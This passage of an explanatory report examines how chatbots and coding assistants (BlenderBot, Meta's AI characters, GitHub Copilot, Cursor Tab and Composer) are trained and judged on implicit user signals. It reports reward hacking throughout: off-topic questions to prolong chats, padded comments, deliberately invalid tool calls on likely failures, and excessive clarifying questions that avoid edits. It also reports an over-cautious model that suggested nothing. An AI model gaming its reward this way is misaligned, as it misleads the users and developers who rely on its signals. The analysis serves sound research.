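Every method of picking replies made the chatbot ask for information more often. Picking by BlenderBot's own probability, without any user signal, raised the share of replies that asked for information from 32.5 to 43 percent. The non-negative and 5-word labels raised it to 60 and 56 percent, and 8 percent of the replies picked with these labels asked for something off-topic, compared with 3 percent originally. Pang and colleagues suspect that the chatbot was asking slightly irrelevant questions to keep the user talking.

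When the researchers left out the picked replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the 20-word label's lead grew to about 16 points and the joy label's to about 17. They took this as a reason to combine such signals with safeguards. But they removed bad replies only from the new method's results, not from the ordinary BlenderBot's, so the comparison favoured the new method.

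### Judging one reply at a time

Pang and colleagues' judges saw only one new reply per conversation. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what such a test can miss. When a user tells the paper's chatbot "you're weird", it replies "i'm sorry", which seems reasonable. In a live conversation, the same chatbot replies "no" to a user who feels sad and then apologises over and over.

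A question can look attentive in one reply, but a chatbot that asks for information in six out of ten replies may become tiresome. Pang and colleagues suggest that putting the new version online and collecting fresh feedback would correct such habits. They did not do this, so the study can't show whether the 20-word label leads people to write more, the joy label makes them happier, or either label brings them back.

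The study also doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained the chatbot itself on these labels. Picking among replies, as Chai also did, limits how much more common a habit can become, and repeated training would remove that limit. Pang and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning might need protection against reward hacking because their classifiers make many mistakes. In 2026, Nie and colleagues still described how to use signals like these in reinforcement learning as an open question.

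### Laughter, words typed and live conversations

An earlier, small-scale project at MIT did train chatbots on such signals and test them in live conversations. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 small chatbots on a website, collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies, and calculated a reward from seven measures.

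| Measure | How they calculated it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.5 if the chatbot's message has a question word, plus 0.5 if it has a question mark | 0.157 |
| Laughter | number of times "ha" appears in the user's reply | 0.153 |
| Words typed | number of words in the user's reply | 0.148 |
| Sentiment | score from a model that predicts which emojis fit a text | 0.142 |
| Change in sentiment | whether the most positive moment comes after the most negative one | 0.142 |
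| Similarity | how close the two messages are in meaning | 0.138 |
| Conversation length | number of turns, shared out among the messages | 0.120 |

The conversation-length reward for the message at position n in a conversation of N messages was N × γ^(N−n), where γ is a discount below 1. With γ at 0.5 and ten messages, the ninth message gets 5 and the fifth gets about 0.3. Most of the reward therefore goes to the messages just before the user left, which Chai's continuation label marks 0.

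The question measure depends only on the chatbot's own words, so it was easy to exploit. One version, trained without a penalty for drifting from ordinary language, asked a question in every message and always wrote up to the length limit, often in sentences that made no sense. With the penalty, the chatbots wrote plausible text and became noticeably more polite and cheerful.

Jaques and colleagues also trained separate chatbots on one measure at a time. Paid users talked to each one and rated it from 1 to 7 on five qualities, such as fluency and empathy, for a maximum total of 35. The chatbot trained on users' sentiment scored 15.4, compared with 13.7 for words typed, 13.0 for laughter and 13.0 for upvotes and downvotes. Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals are a more scalable source of training data than votes, which users seldom gave. But training on a signal did not reliably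 produce more of it, as the chatbot trained on words typed was not the best at getting users to type.

Sentiment no longer had an advantage over votes in a larger follow-up with a different base model. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained on the 45,179 exchanges left after removing profanity and invalid messages. The totals were 14.4 for sentiment, 14.5 for votes and 14.3 for laughter, with margins of about 2 points. Upvoted replies tended to draw more laughter and more positive messages from users than other replies did, but they did not score higher on conversation length, so the researchers left that measure out of the new reward.

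The original language model, without this training, scored 16.0, while the best chatbot trained on the combined reward scored 12.2. The trained chatbots drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users but repeated themselves more. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small dataset led the chatbots to stick to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. Of the chatbots trained on a single measure, the one rewarded for avoiding repetition had the highest total score, 15.5.

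## Engagement signals in Meta's AI characters

Pang and colleagues used their signals only to choose among BlenderBot's replies. Meta later put several signals into the training data for its AI characters, chatbots that users create, share and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie et al., March 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025.

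The team wanted people to use the characters more often and to write more when they did. It could not train on that outcome directly, because a week of use depends on many replies. Instead, it scored each reply, basing most of the score on paid annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. It trained a preference model with 70 billion parameters to predict these rankings, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

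Nie and colleagues trusted the annotators more than the users because user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. The annotators' choices were noisy too. In an experiment with three annotators per pair, a trained model agreed with a single annotator's choice about 60 percent of the time, hardly more than before training. On pairs where all three agreed, it matched their choice 71 percent of the time, up from 67 percent. A developer can pay three people to judge the same pair, but a live reply usually gets a reaction from one user at most.

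### Five predictors, two kept

The team also built a predictor for each of five user signals.

| Signal | What the user does | What the team took it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | sends another message within ten minutes | the reply was engaging |
| Heart | reacts to the reply with a "love" emoji | the reply struck an emotional chord |
| Thumbs up | reacts with a thumbs-up emoji | the reply was helpful or accurate |
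| Thumbs down | reacts with a thumbs-down emoji | the reply was poor, wrong or unhelpful |
| Written feedback | comments on the reply in writing | the reply needs improvement |

Most of the predictors were classifiers trained with the cross-entropy loss. The label was 1 if the user gave the signal and 0 if not, so silence again counted as a 0. The ten-minute limit makes the continuation label available quickly, but users who reply later than that are wrongly labeled as not having continued.

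The team kept only the predictors for continuation and thumbs up, which it found the most consistent. In a small study, these two mostly agreed with the preference model about which version of the chatbot was better, and their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12. These results are a weak reason to trust the predictors, because a predictor that agrees with the preference model adds little to it, and version 12 was the one that made people write less.

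The two predictors only helped to rank candidate training examples in rejection sampling. A model writes several replies to each prompt from real conversations, and the team scores them and keeps the best one if its score passes a fixed minimum. The chatbot then learns to imitate these replies. Reinforcement learning instead repeats the scoring at every step, which gives the chatbot more chances to exploit a flawed score.

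Nie and colleagues report no A/B test comparing training with and without the two predictors, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much the signals contributed to the characters' success.

### Four biases

Nie and colleagues concluded that a chatbot should not be trained directly against the predictors, because four biases in users' reactions make the predictors easy to exploit. They describe the biases but give no measurements of them.

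Users rarely rate a clarifying question. Suppose a user asks a travel-guide character to plan a weekend away, and the character asks about her budget and whether she is bringing children. She answers without rating the question, then gives the plan a thumbs-up. The plan gets a 1, and the question that made it good gets a 0. A chatbot trained on such labels would skip the question and write a long plan based on guesses. The team found that its models for predicting thumbs ratings favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions.

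Thumbs-up reactions also cluster at the end of conversations, where characters say things like "have a good night". Hearts followed the same pattern in Meta AI, where training on them taught the assistant to say goodbye too early. The continuation label has the opposite problem, since the last reply in every conversation gets a 0. Using thumbs-up and continuation together, which the team did not test, might cancel some of the error, because an early "good night" should lower the predicted chance of another message.

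The balance of positive and negative reactions also depends on the type of conversation, and Nie and colleagues contrast romantic role play with requests for images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two are equally common, and that 90 percent of reactions are positive in role play and 50 percent in image requests. A predictor that used only the type of conversation would still rank a random positive example above a random negative one about 74 percent of the time, counting ties as half. It would look fairly accurate without measuring the quality of the reply. In training, it would give every reply to the same prompt about the same score, unless a reply changed the type of conversation. For example, a character could raise its score by answering a request for a picture with a flirtatious remark.

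Finally, a user's mood earlier in the conversation affects their reaction to the latest reply. A user who has praised a character's story three times will probably give the next instalment a thumbs-up even if it is dull, and a user still annoyed by a mistake may mark down a good reply. The predictors took the whole conversation as input and gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had been earlier.

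Rejection sampling limits the damage from these biases but doesn't remove it. The minimum score is the same for every prompt, so if the total includes the two predictors, replies from cheerful conversations will pass more often. Even the preference model's scores were not comparable across prompts. When the team selected prompts with the lowest average scores to find difficult ones, it got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, because long conversations received lower scores regardless of reply quality. The team then switched to prompts whose replies varied most in score.

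Earlier messages can also influence the chatbot's style. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so the reward could not favour emojis directly. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They attribute the rise to the chatbot copying the emojis in earlier messages. Another possibility is that the reward model favoured cheerful wording, which tends to come with emojis.

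### Breadth and depth

Meta compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10 percent of traffic in each group. It then calculated two measures for each group.

Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in which a user was active:

breadth = (1 / n) × Σ (periods in which user i was active / periods in the test)

Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all:

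depth = total use by everyone in the group / number of users with any use

The result of the test is the lift, the percentage change from the control group:

lift = 100 × (measure in the test group / measure in the control group − 1)

Nie and colleagues give daily participation and total messages sent as examples, so a period is probably a day and the amount of use is probably the number of messages sent. The figures for an invented group of four users might look like this.

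| User | Active days out of 7 | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Daily user | 7 | 140 |
| Weekend user | 2 | 30 |
| One-time user | 1 | 10 |
| Absent user | 0 | 0 |

Breadth is 10 active days out of a possible 28, or 36 percent. Depth is 180 messages divided by three active users, or 60.

Because depth leaves out people who never show up, it can fall when the chatbot gains a user and rise when it loses one. If a new version persuaded the absent user to send one message, breadth would rise by 10 percent, but depth would fall by 25 percent, to about 45. If the new version drove away the one-time user, breadth would fall by 10 percent, but depth would rise by 42 percent, to 85, so a company that looked only at depth would prefer this version.

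The team based its margins of error on each user's total for the week, which Meta's heart test had not done.

### What eight releases achieved

The table shows the lifts, with 95 percent margins, for the eight versions released after the launch. It also shows each version's win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the preference model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. One set of prompts came from public users, and the other came from internal conversations in which contractors, researchers and content specialists tried out the characters.

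| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (± 1.3) | +3.5% (± 4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% (± 1.0) | +1.4% (± 4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% (± 1.2) | +3.8% (± 3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% (± 1.0) | +18.2% (± 2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% (± 0.4) | −2.9% (± 2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (± 0.6) | +19.4% (± 2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
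| 14 | +8.8% (± 2.4) | +11.2% (± 3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (± 0.5) | +5.0% (± 1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

In Nie and colleagues' results, six of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth, although they write that seven did. Breadth fell slightly with version 8, and depth fell with version 12. For four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14), the gains on both measures exceeded the margins of error.

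Better rewards explain only part of these gains, because the versions also differed in other ways. Version 9 let users ask a character for a picture, and the team credits this feature with the version's 1.7 percent gain in breadth. Version 10 could send pictures without being asked, which the team considers the main reason for that version's gain.

The choice of prompts for reinforcement learning also affected engagement. A model trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version had 10.6 percent more depth and 1.6 percent more breadth than one trained on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. This is the clearest evidence in *CharacterFlywheel* for training on on-policy data, or at least data close to it.

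### Version 12 and the 65 percent limit

Version 12, released in November 2024, had the highest win rate of any release on user traffic. The preference model scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7 percent of the time. However, depth fell by 2.9 percent. Breadth did not change, so the drop in depth probably did not come from an influx of light users. On internal traffic, the win rate was only 43.7 percent.

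Nie and colleagues diagnose overfitting, arguing that training pushed the chatbot towards kinds of reply that the preference model had rarely seen and could not score reliably. This is plausible because the preference model's accuracy dropped quickly on new data. A version trained on annotations up to 18 October 2024 matched the annotators' choices in the next month's batch only 55.7 percent of the time for saved conversations and 51.0 percent for live ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After training on the new batch as well, it reached 72.5 and 62.8 percent.

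The team also blames heavy emoji use, but it found emojis in 16.7 percent of version 12's replies, compared with 20.2 percent for version 10, which did well.

After this failure, the team decided to keep the preference model's win rate below 65 percent, ideally at 60 percent, though elsewhere in the paper the limit is 70 percent. The team also decided to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning.

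One failure is too little evidence for a limit as precise as 65 percent. On user traffic, version 11 had a win rate of 66.5 percent and raised depth by 18.2 percent, while version 14 had a win rate of 68.1 percent and produced the largest gain in breadth. A strict 65 percent limit would have blocked both. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the new rules, but version 14 exceeded the limit on user traffic. The three versions with the lowest win rates had small or uncertain gains. Between 52 and 68 percent, higher win rates went with larger gains, if anything.

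A limit of 70 percent would fit all eight releases, but only because the team saw the failure before choosing the number. Other rules fit equally well, since version 12 also had the lowest win rate on internal traffic and the largest gap between its two win rates, at 27 points, compared with 11 for version 14 and less than 6 for the rest. The gap is the more convincing warning. A real improvement should raise both win rates, so a large gap suggests that the chatbot has learned the quirks of one set of prompts. Still, a second failure with a small gap would undermine this rule too.

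The failure was also mild, and it looks bad mainly in comparison with the gains of versions 11 and 13. The 95 percent interval for the change in depth runs from a 5.6 percent loss to a 0.2 percent loss, so the true effect may have been close to zero.

### What a week leaves out

A new version can be popular for a week because it is new. If the lifts from all eight releases lasted and added up, breadth would have ended up about 21 percent higher than at launch, and depth about 74 percent higher. None of the seven-day tests shows whether they did. Nie and colleagues report a rising trend in overall engagement but acknowledge that model updates don't explain all of it. Releases came 19 to 41 days apart, so a month-long test would often have overlapped with the next version.

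Evidence on longer use suggests that early appeal can fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, the model Meta also used for its characters, to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. The eager versions joked, claimed feelings and talked about themselves, while the others were cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

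After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the lead had fallen to 4 points. It shrank by about 0.36 points per session, so it would still have been nearly 10 at the end of the first week. A seven-day test would have missed most of the decline.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster over the month. Participants did not find these versions more helpful, and four weeks of use brought no detectable improvement in their mental or social health. A user who is attached but not benefiting might well keep coming back, which would count as success under Meta's two measures.

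The trial is not a direct test of Meta's characters because it compared warm chatbots with cold ones, rather than a new version with the previous one. Participants also talked to the chatbot on a fixed schedule, so their ratings don't show who would have returned by choice. A short test can also understate a gain. At Chai, the improvement in return visits grew over thirty days. A longer A/B test would show whether the characters' gains grew or shrank, but it would need other measures to show whether people were better off.

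One week may also be too short for attachment to appear. According to earlier research cited in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form. The 2025 study asked people to use the companion app Replika every day for three weeks, then checked four weeks later whether they were still using it.

Nie and colleagues list well-being among the purposes of Meta's characters, but the breadth and depth measures count only activity, and they count a teenager's messages the same as an adult's. Meta has since restricted teenagers' use for reasons that neither measure captures. In October 2025, it announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with AI characters (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). In January 2026, it paused teenagers' access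 to the characters worldwide (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). The company said it was developing a version for teenagers that would be limited to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies.

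## Accepted suggestions and surviving code in GitHub Copilot and Cursor

Meta judged its AI characters by how much people used them, because a chat with a character leaves little to check afterward. Programming assistants produce code, so GitHub Copilot, an assistant that works inside code editors, and Cursor, an editor built around such an assistant, can record whether a programmer inserted a piece of code and whether it was still in her project later.

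Both products have a completion tool. When the programmer types or moves her cursor, the tool sends the surrounding code to a model, which predicts what she will write next. If the tool shows the prediction, she can press Tab to insert it, press Escape to dismiss it, or keep typing. After inserting it, she may edit it, delete it, or leave it alone.

Programmers react to suggestions far more often than chatbot users react to answers. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a deployment at the company ZoomInfo in which programmers accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions. By comparison, Meta AI's users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand.

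### What to count

The accept rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown. JetBrains, which makes code editors, uses two further measures in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026). The cancel rate is the share of shown suggestions that programmers dismiss by pressing Escape, clicking or moving the cursor. JetBrains doesn't count typing on as cancelling, because an active dismissal is more likely to mean that the suggestion annoyed the programmer. The ratio of completed code is the share of all characters in the editor that came from completions.

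Other metrics track what happens to code after the user accepts it. GitHub counts accepted-and-retained characters, and Cursor measures edit persistence, which is whether the model's code is still there after a stated time. The hypothetical morning below shows how much the choice of metric matters.

| Suggestion | What the programmer does | Accepted | Characters accepted | Characters left next day |
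|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket and semicolon, 2 characters | presses Tab | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole function, 200 characters | presses Tab, then deletes most of it | 1 | 200 | 50 |
| One line, 80 characters | ignores it and types the same line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Comment, 60 characters | presses Escape | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her accept rate is 50 percent and her cancel rate is 25 percent. If she typed 298 characters herself, the ratio of completed code is 202 out of 500, or about 40 percent. The bracket and the function count equally toward the accept rate, but the function counts 100 times as much as the bracket in accepted characters and 25 times as much in retained characters.

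The third suggestion was right but scores 0 on every measure. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of how students use completion tools, found that they often work this way. Some typed out the suggested code by hand, sometimes pressing Tab partway through, and most of these students then modified it immediately.

### Why a high accept rate can mislead

GitHub optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible accept rate, and its *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) reported progress as a 6 percent relative gain in acceptance. By October 2025 the company had changed its view. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that a heavy focus on acceptance can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Closing brackets, for example, are easy to predict, so a model can get many of them accepted without saving programmers much work.

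A developer can also raise the acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions, as Cognition, which makes the rival editor Windsurf, points out in *Windsurf Tab v2*. Suppose a programmer pauses 1,000 times. The model's suggestion has an 80 percent chance of acceptance at 100 of those pauses, a 40 percent chance at 300, and a 10 percent chance at 600.

| Suggestions the tool shows | Shown | Accepted | Accept rate |
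|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |
| Those with at least a 40% chance | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Those with an 80% chance | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The model is identical in all three rows. From top to bottom, the accept rate triples and the number of accepted suggestions falls by more than two thirds. When Cognition trained its new model, it therefore held the frequency of suggestions constant and aimed for more accepted characters. It reports 54 percent more characters per prediction on average at the same accept rate.

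Counting characters creates a different incentive, which is to write more. In an early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning, the model wrote longer completions padded with comments, and GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones. GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused this. Measuring retained characters might not expose such padding, because an unnecessary comment doesn't break the program and a programmer may never delete it.

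### How GitHub trains Copilot

For its October 2025 completion model, GitHub started with a model trained on code from nearly 10 million repositories and trained it further on artificial examples in which it had to fill a gap in existing code. GitHub then used reinforcement learning to reward code that compiles, follows the project's style, stays on task and saves manual effort.

In GitHub's account, it uses users' reactions mainly at the end of development, when it runs an A/B test to decide whether to ship a model. The new model raised the accept rate by 12 percent and accepted-and-retained characters by 20 percent. It also responded 35 percent faster, so some of the gain may come from suggestions appearing before the programmer had kept typing.

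Copilot's next edit suggestions predict changes to existing code as well as new text at the cursor. If a programmer renames a function, the tool can propose the new name in code that calls it. GitHub first trained this model on pull requests, which are sets of changes that colleagues review before merging them into a project. The model became too cautious and often suggested nothing. Pull requests show finished changes but not the order in which someone made them, and they contain almost no examples where the right action was to do nothing. GitHub then trained on recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers.

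Later versions added reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading whether each edit is correct and easy for the programmer to read on the screen. This let GitHub train on code without a recorded next edit.

GitHub published A/B test results for three releases in 2025, each compared with the model then in use. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming all the figures are relative changes and acceptance is measured per suggestion shown.

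| Release | Hide rate | Shown rate | Accept rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | −17.5% | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −20.0% | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −25.6% | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The November release had the highest accept rate, but programmers probably accepted slightly fewer suggestions from it and saw many fewer that they didn't want. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an unwanted suggestion does. Some users told GitHub that the tool made suggestions too often, and others wanted it to make them more often.

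In GitHub's newest account of this training, *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026) describe a separate model that predicts where in a file the programmer will edit next, even several screens away. They replayed recorded editing sessions and turned each cursor movement into a training example, so the signal doesn't require a reaction to any suggestion. In internal use the model jumped too often because the data held too few examples of staying put, so they added more. An A/B test then showed 23 percent more code written through next edit suggestions, but programmers rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones.

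To make the model more selective, Duvvur and colleagues added a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded a predicted jump according to how close it was to the cursor's later position. They report, without giving figures, that this increased the amount of code written and reduced rejections. The cursor's later position is easy to record, but using it as the label treats whatever the programmer did as the right answer. If a programmer renames a function and forgets to update a call 200 lines down, the model could lose reward for proposing the missing fix.

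Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has been able to train on data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opt out. This includes suggestions they accepted or modified, the surrounding code and thumbs ratings. GitHub says training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt, so the new data will underrepresent the code of large companies.

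### When a suggestion pays in Cursor Tab

Cursor has trained its completion model, Tab, directly on acceptances. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) starts from the problem that unwanted suggestions break a programmer's concentration. A simple remedy is to predict whether the programmer will accept a suggestion and hide it if acceptance is unlikely. In 2022, Copilot did this with a score computed from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing when the score was below 15 percent.

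Cursor wanted Tab itself to hold back, so Jackson and colleagues put the cost of an unwanted suggestion into the reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p is above 0.25, so a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is better than one in four. One acceptance offsets three rejections. A developer can set any other threshold t by giving a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection, which makes the expected reward p − t.

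In the example of the 1,000 pauses, showing every suggestion would earn 10, because the 260 acceptances barely outweigh the 740 rejections. Showing only suggestions with at least an 80 percent chance of acceptance would earn 55, and lowering the threshold to 40 percent would earn 100, the most of the three. The reward therefore discourages both showing every suggestion and showing only those most likely to be accepted.

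To train on this reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. A policy is a rule, here the Tab model, that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. The method rests on this formula:

∇J = E[ R(s, a) × ∇ ln π(a | s) ]

J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward. ∇ stands for the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters, and E for an average over many cases. Training makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, and less likely if the reward was negative.

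Suppose the model has one parameter, the log-odds of showing a suggestion in some situation, and currently shows it half the time. The derivative of ln π(show) with respect to that parameter is 0.5. Each acceptance pushes the parameter up by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, each rejection pushes it down by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and withholding has no effect because its reward is 0. If programmers accept four of ten shown suggestions, the total is +0.75 and the model will show more of them. If they accept one of ten, the total is −0.75 and it will show fewer. The model never has to output a probability of acceptance, although it may learn something equivalent.

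The formula holds only for on-policy data, meaning reactions to the current version of the model. Once training has changed the model, the old reactions no longer give the correct average, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect new ones. This took 1.5 to 2 hours per step in 2025. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests in that time. Data can still be scarce in some situations. If the model has almost stopped suggesting code in a certain kind of file, it gets almost no reactions there, and training would be slow to correct a mistake.

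Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, since it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code. Jackson and colleagues report that the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with a 28 percent higher accept rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. If the old accept rate was 30 percent, the number of unaccepted suggestions fell by about 30 percent.

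A single threshold can't suit everyone. In Cognition's interviews, some users called a model too aggressive, while others said the same model wasn't bold enough. Cognition now lets Windsurf users choose a level of aggressiveness, which is similar to letting each user set the threshold t.

### A ten-second rule

Cursor's post doesn't say exactly when Tab counts a suggestion as rejected. Pressing Escape is a clear rejection, but the tool's developer also needs a rule for when the programmer does nothing. RLinf, an open-source project for reinforcement learning, published one in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), its attempt to reproduce Cursor's method. The team modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to report "accepted" when the user presses Tab, and "not accepted" if she makes another edit first or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds.

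The same behaviour can therefore yield opposite labels under different rules. If a programmer reads a 20-line suggestion for 12 seconds and then accepts it by pressing Tab, the rule has already recorded a rejection. It also records a rejection if she answers the phone, or if she likes the suggestion and types it out herself. Long suggestions take longer to read, so the rule would mislabel them more often than short ones, and a model trained on its labels might learn to write less. A 60-second limit would record fewer false rejections from slow readers, but the tool's developer would wait longer for each label. Under JetBrains' definition, neither the phone call nor the typing would count as a cancellation.

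RLinf had too few real users to test how much this matters, so a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored the completions from 0 to 10 instead. After training on 3,000 Python examples, a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, raised its average score on 1,000 test examples from 4.532 to 6.897. A version more than 20 times its size scored 6.545. The gain probably reflects DeepSeek-V3.1's scoring preferences as well as better code, since RLinf appears to have used the same judge for training and testing. The result shows that the software works, but not how programmers would react to the completions.

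### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent, in 2026. A user describes a change, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. The user judges the result as a whole, so there is no single Tab press to count.

In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two ways Cursor measures how well its agent did. The first is the Keep Rate, the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. A low rate means that the user had to correct the work or ask for another attempt. The second uses a language model to read the user's reply. Cursor treats moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success and pasting in an error report as a sign of failure. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, treated most unrelated follow-ups in WildChat as neutral. Treating a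 new request as a sign of success is safer in programming, where a user who builds on broken code soon finds out.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains on such reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version for any decline in quality, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Even then, the reward is noisy and training needs large batches to make progress.

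Cursor uses live conversations because simulating the computer an agent runs on is much easier than simulating the person giving it instructions. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3 percent faster.

Cursor reported these figures itself, and its post does not include margins of error, the sample size or the time after which an edit counted as persisting. If the change is relative and 70 of every 100 edits persisted before, about 71.6 would have persisted afterwards. The gain in speed also complicates the comparison, because users who wait less may complain less about the same code. Cursor's description suggests that it also built the reward from persistence and complaints, in which case they are not an independent check.

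Cursor expects fewer but clearer signals as agents take on longer jobs, because a user who returns after several hours judges a finished result. One such signal is whether the user merges a pull request. In June 2026, about a third of one-turn conversations with Cursor's cloud agents, which work in the background, led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five conversations of 12 or more turns. Cursor reports that users merged 67 percent of the pull requests from the one-turn conversations and 59 percent of those from the longer ones. That works out to roughly 22 merged pull requests per 100 short conversations and at least 47 per 100 long ones. Long conversations with a coding agent are therefore often productive, though people may also give up early on tasks that are going badly.

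### Avoiding the penalty

Training on live users exposed flaws in Composer's reward. The agent acts through tool calls, which are commands such as "read this file". Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer then began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1, and Composer has a 20 percent chance of succeeding at a task. An honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.6. A broken tool call removes the example from training, which has the same effect as a reward of 0. Training would make honest attempts at such tasks less likely without directly discouraging broken calls, so the share of broken calls would grow. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures, so a broken call earns −1, less than the expected reward of an honest attempt.

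The other flaw was that Composer could avoid any penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky change, because part of the reward came from its edits and a question contains none. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but their reward never penalised asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. They noticed this while monitoring the edit rate and changed the reward to stabilise it, but they don't explain how.

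Cursor's reward placed a missing edit between a good result and a bad one, which made asking a question the better choice whenever a bad result was likely. Meta's predictors for its AI characters had the opposite flaw. They counted an unrated reply as 0, the lowest label, and so scored long answers above clarifying questions. The value a developer gives to a missing signal determines whether the model errs towards asking or answering. Tab uses the same scoring on purpose, because earning 0 for showing nothing teaches it to hold back suggestions.

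Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is riskier with live users but also easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will object. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That condition is hard to meet. The reward did not correct either flaw, and Cursor found the excess of questions by watching a statistic that was not part of the reward.

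An overall reward also does little to correct one bad step. Cursor explains that in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, a single mistaken tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. For some mistakes, Cursor now inserts a short written hint where the error occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model towards the probabilities it gives with the hint in its context. This closely resembles the self-distillation that Kleine Buening and colleagues applied to users' complaints, with Cursor's hint in place of the user's message.

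### Acceptance, productivity and quality

GitHub's own early research supports the accept rate, but only as a measure of how productive users feel. Ziegler and colleagues asked Copilot users how it affected their productivity and compared the answers with usage data. The accept rate matched their answers better than measures of how long the code persisted did.

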